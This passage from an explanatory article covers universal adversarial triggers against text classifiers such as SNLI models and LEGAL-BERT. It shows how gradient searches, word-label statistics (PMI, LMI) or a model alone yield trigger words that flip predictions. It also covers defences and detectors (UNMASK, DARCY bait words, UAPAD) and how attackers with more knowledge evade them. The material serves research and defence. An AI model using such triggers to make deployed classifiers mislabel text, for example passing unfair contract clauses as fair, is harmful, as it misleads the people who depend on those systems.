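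Suppose the current word's vector is (0, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). A candidate at (−1, 2) scores −0.8 and one at (1, 1) scores 0.2, so the search ranks the first ahead of the second. The search requires the model's gradients, but anyone can use the finished trigger without them.

### Label clues in SNLI

The clearest link between triggers and training data comes from SNLI, a dataset in which each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

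*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that this procedure left clues to the label in the hypotheses. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67.0% of examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset built in a similar way, it was right about 53% of the time.

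The clues seem to come from shortcuts the workers took. They often contradicted a caption by negating it, so "nobody" and "never" became typical of contradictions. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably became typical because so many photos showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

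### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how strongly a word is associated with a label. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The table uses invented counts from 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 with each label. The last two columns give each word's PMI with contradiction, using natural logarithms.

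| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI | PMI, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| man | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| outdoors | 80 | 15 | 5 | −1.90 | −0.24 |
| zeppelin | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Of the 100 hypotheses with "nobody", 90% are contradictions, which is 2.7 times the overall share of one third. The word's PMI with contradiction is the logarithm of 2.7, or 0.99. "Zeppelin" scores even higher, but it appears in only two hypotheses, both contradictions, which is weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count before calculating PMI. "Zeppelin" then has 102 contradictions in 302 uses, close to a third, and its score falls almost to zero.

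### How closely the triggers match

Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two networks, DA (2016) and ESIM (2017), to search for single words to put in front of SNLI hypotheses. They also tested the words on a version of DA with ELMo word vectors, which was not used in the search. The table shows percent accuracy for each correct label.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
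|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the start of the hypothesis. The researchers then ranked all words in SNLI hypotheses by their PMI with each label and checked where ten trigger words per label fell. Of these 30 words, 23 ranked above the 95th percentile, compared with the one or two expected by chance. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. A few triggers ranked low, such as "conspicuous" at the 22nd percentile and "adoptive" at the 27th.

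The match was closest for triggers towards contradiction, where all ten words were above the 95th percentile, and weakest for triggers towards entailment, where only five were. The entailment triggers also mostly failed to change the models' answers. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with word overlap between the two sentences, which a fixed word cannot increase for every example. Gururangan and colleagues found such a pattern in the dataset, where the hypothesis used only words from the premise in 8.8% of entailment examples, compared with 0.2% of the others.

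Words with very high PMI for contradiction can also work as attacks without a search. Wallace and colleagues chose "no", "tv" and "naked" this way, and the words lowered DA's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively.

### What the match leaves open

Word counts alone predicted which words would change the models' answers. This is good evidence that the models use the association between words and labels, but it doesn't establish that the association alone causes each error.

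A trigger can change the meaning of the text it is added to. "No" or "nobody" in front of a hypothesis may read as a negation, so even a model that understood the sentence might switch to contradiction. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem with triggers against a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 top triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "neither". The first of them lowered the model's F1 to 0.014 but also reversed the meaning of the claims. Triggers did less damage when the search also had to preserve meaning.

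Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, found that two-word triggers lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews to under 3%. After they filtered out attacked texts that were too different from the originals, accuracy was 28% to 30%. But changed meaning can't easily explain every result, since "tv" did more damage to DA than "no" did, even though "tv" doesn't negate anything.

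The models also used evidence other than typical words. Gururangan and colleagues tested three of them on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, where the clues in the hypothesis are missing or misleading. The best model was 72.7% accurate on these and 93.4% accurate on the rest. The gap suggests the models relied heavily on these clues, but 72.7% is far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

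Some associations between words and labels reflect facts a model should learn. "Animal", for example, is typical of entailment partly because a dog is an animal. Removing examples with telltale words can also create new clues. If a developer deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

### Trigger words from counts alone

Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, tested how well an attacker could fool a classifier using its training data, without access to the model itself. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to find unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms, and it correctly identified about 80% of them. The attacker's goal was to make unfair clauses pass as fair.

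They inserted the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses, chosen in one test by PMI and in another by local mutual information, or LMI. LMI is a reweighted form of PMI, usually defined as

$$\text{LMI}(w,c) = p(w,c)\,\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The extra factor favours words that occur often with the label. Calculated without smoothing from the invented SNLI counts, the LMI with contradiction is 0.030 for "nobody" and only 0.0007 for "zeppelin".

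The weighting is especially useful here because 89.5% of the training clauses were fair. A word that occurs only in fair clauses has a PMI of just $\ln(1/0.895)$, or 0.11, whether it occurs once or a thousand times. The PMI list therefore included "berlin", "android" and "organiser", while the LMI list had everyday contract words such as "information", "payment" and "rights".

The LMI words lowered accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%, while the PMI words lowered it only to about 76%. The PMI result is also a rough control for length. Adding eight unrelated words lowered accuracy by about four points, so most of the LMI words' effect came from the choice of words and not from the added length.

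Triggers found with the model's gradients were much stronger. Eight-word triggers lowered accuracy to between 12.8% and 22.6%, depending on their position and whether the search could use word fragments. The LMI words achieved only about a third of that drop. Many of the stronger triggers used courtroom language that appears in neither list. The three-word trigger "witness should testify", for example, lowered accuracy to 58.4%. Such words might reflect the legal documents LEGAL-BERT was trained on before the contracts, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. If they do, a trigger can expose an association that is absent from the developer's own dataset.

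### Typical words from the model alone

An attacker may instead have the model and none of its training data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, recover words typical of each label from the model itself:

1. Start with a sequence of "the" and replace its words, guided by gradients, until the model is as confident as possible in one label.
2. Repeat this with different lengths and starting words to build a set of artificial texts for each label.
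3. Search for a trigger on the artificial texts as if they were real ones.

For a film-review classifier, the artificial positive texts consisted of words such as "captivating" and "artistry", and the negative ones of words such as "spiritless" and "laziest". The artificial texts for SNLI were unreadable strings, but they still led to effective triggers. A search using 400 of them in place of 9,000 real texts produced "nobody", as the search with real data had. This word lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to 0.06%.

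The film-review result is less convincing. The trigger "useless endurance useless" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the search, but "useless" is plainly negative, and a person might also read a review differently if it opened with those words.

The recovered words matched the training data only loosely. Singla and colleagues list examples with PMI percentiles above 98, but the averages for all recovered words ranged from 68 to 82, depending on the dataset and label. Random words would average about 50. The method therefore recovers information about the data, mixed with many words that are not strongly associated with the label.

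### Removing clues instead of adding them

Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis can show that the word is able to change an answer. To show that a model relied on a clue in an ordinary text, an experimenter has to take the clue out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this test:

1. A large language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation, in the form of short computer checks.
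2. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A further test keeps those with which the target model predicts the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
4. A language model edits texts to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits.
5. The target model's probability for the associated label $y$ is compared before and after the edit, as $\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$. A clear fall on average means that the model relied on the pattern.

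In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but this does not show whether a given model uses the word. Of ten patterns tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns BERT used that are typical of contradictions. A sentiment test found no pattern that the models relied on. Two models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts, so a trigger that works on one model is incomplete evidence about the data.

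Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to rebalance the training examples. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on such shortcuts.

The method is recent, but BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the evidence for newer systems is more limited. Ravuru and Srivastava also found surface patterns associated with the preferred answers in RewardBench2, a dataset for testing reward models, which score the output of large language models. In that case they examined only the data, so the result doesn't show that any reward model uses those patterns. Research on triggers also continues, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), for instance, looks for natural-sounding triggers to use against sentiment classifiers.

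### Planting trigger words as bait

Because trigger searches tend to find strong associations between words and labels, a defender can plant such an association and wait for attackers to find it. Le, Park and Lee's detector, DARCY, does this in four steps:

1. For each label, choose one or more bait words. Their example for the positive label is "queen gambit".
2. Add the bait words to a sample of training texts with other labels, and relabel these copies with the label that the bait belongs to.
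3. Train the classifier on the ordinary and baited texts together.
4. Train a second network to recognise baited texts from the classifier's last layer.

An attacker who searches for a trigger for the positive label will then probably find "queen gambit" or something close to it. The second network can also recognise close variants, which an exact-word search would miss.

DARCY also provides evidence about triggers in general. With SNLI, researchers had to infer which associations the models had learned, but in DARCY they created the association themselves, and the search usually found it. However, the bait was an unusually clean clue, because every copy that contained it had the same label.

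The defence depends on how much the attacker knows. Le, Park and Lee tested different levels of attacker knowledge, among other cases, on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and BERT.

| Attacker | Detection |
|---|---|
| Does not know about the bait | AUC of 99% in most cases |
| Skips the 20 most promising words at each step | AUC of 50–75% with one bait word per label, 92–100% with five |
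| Knows about the bait and trains a copy of the detector | Almost no triggers caught with one bait word per label, over 98% with ten or more |
| Has the detector itself | Sharp drop, however many bait words there are |

Bait words reduce accuracy on ordinary text only slightly. In the second test, five per label lowered the classifier's F1 by at most 1.2 points. Detectors designed for other attacks did poorly in the same test. The word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues had an AUC of 52% to 58%, which is unsurprising because triggers don't have to contain misspellings.

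In a simpler defence, the operator attacks the classifier and trains a detector on the resulting triggers. This defence came close to DARCY on BERT, with an AUC of 91% to 98%, but was less reliable on the recurrent network, where its AUC fell as low as 66%.

### Detecting ordinary attacks with a universal perturbation

Universal perturbations can also help detect attacks that change each text differently. Gao and colleagues use one in a detector called UAPAD, which needs neither attacked examples nor the classifier's training data. Their perturbation is a single vector $\delta$, rather than a sequence of words, and they add it to the vectors of the input text.

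To compute it, they start from texts in an unrelated dataset and adjust the texts' vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each. They then search for a vector of limited size that changes as many of these predictions as possible. To check a new text $x$, they run the classifier twice and flag the text if

$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\delta)$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the perturbation, 0.5 in all their experiments. Attacked texts tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so a push that leaves an ordinary text's label unchanged is often enough to change theirs.

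The detector UAPAD was 94% to 96% accurate on AG News, 83% to 87% on SST-2 and 81% to 84% on IMDb when tested on successful attacks against BERT by TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. When the tests also included failed attacks, its accuracy on AG News was between 86% and 92%. Across both kinds of test, it had or tied for the highest accuracy among five detectors in 15 of 18 comparisons. The comparison with density estimation (RDE) in the tests that included failed attacks is doubtful, because five of the six figures published for RDE are identical on SST-2 and IMDb, which suggests a copying error.

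The two runs can take place at the same time, so the detector adds little delay. Checking 1,500 SST-2 texts took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for classifying them without a check.

UAPAD's main weakness is probably its reliance on the decision boundary. Gao and colleagues did not test it on attacks that push texts far past the boundary, like those that weakened RDE. A stronger perturbation might catch more of these attacks, but it would also change the labels of more ordinary texts.
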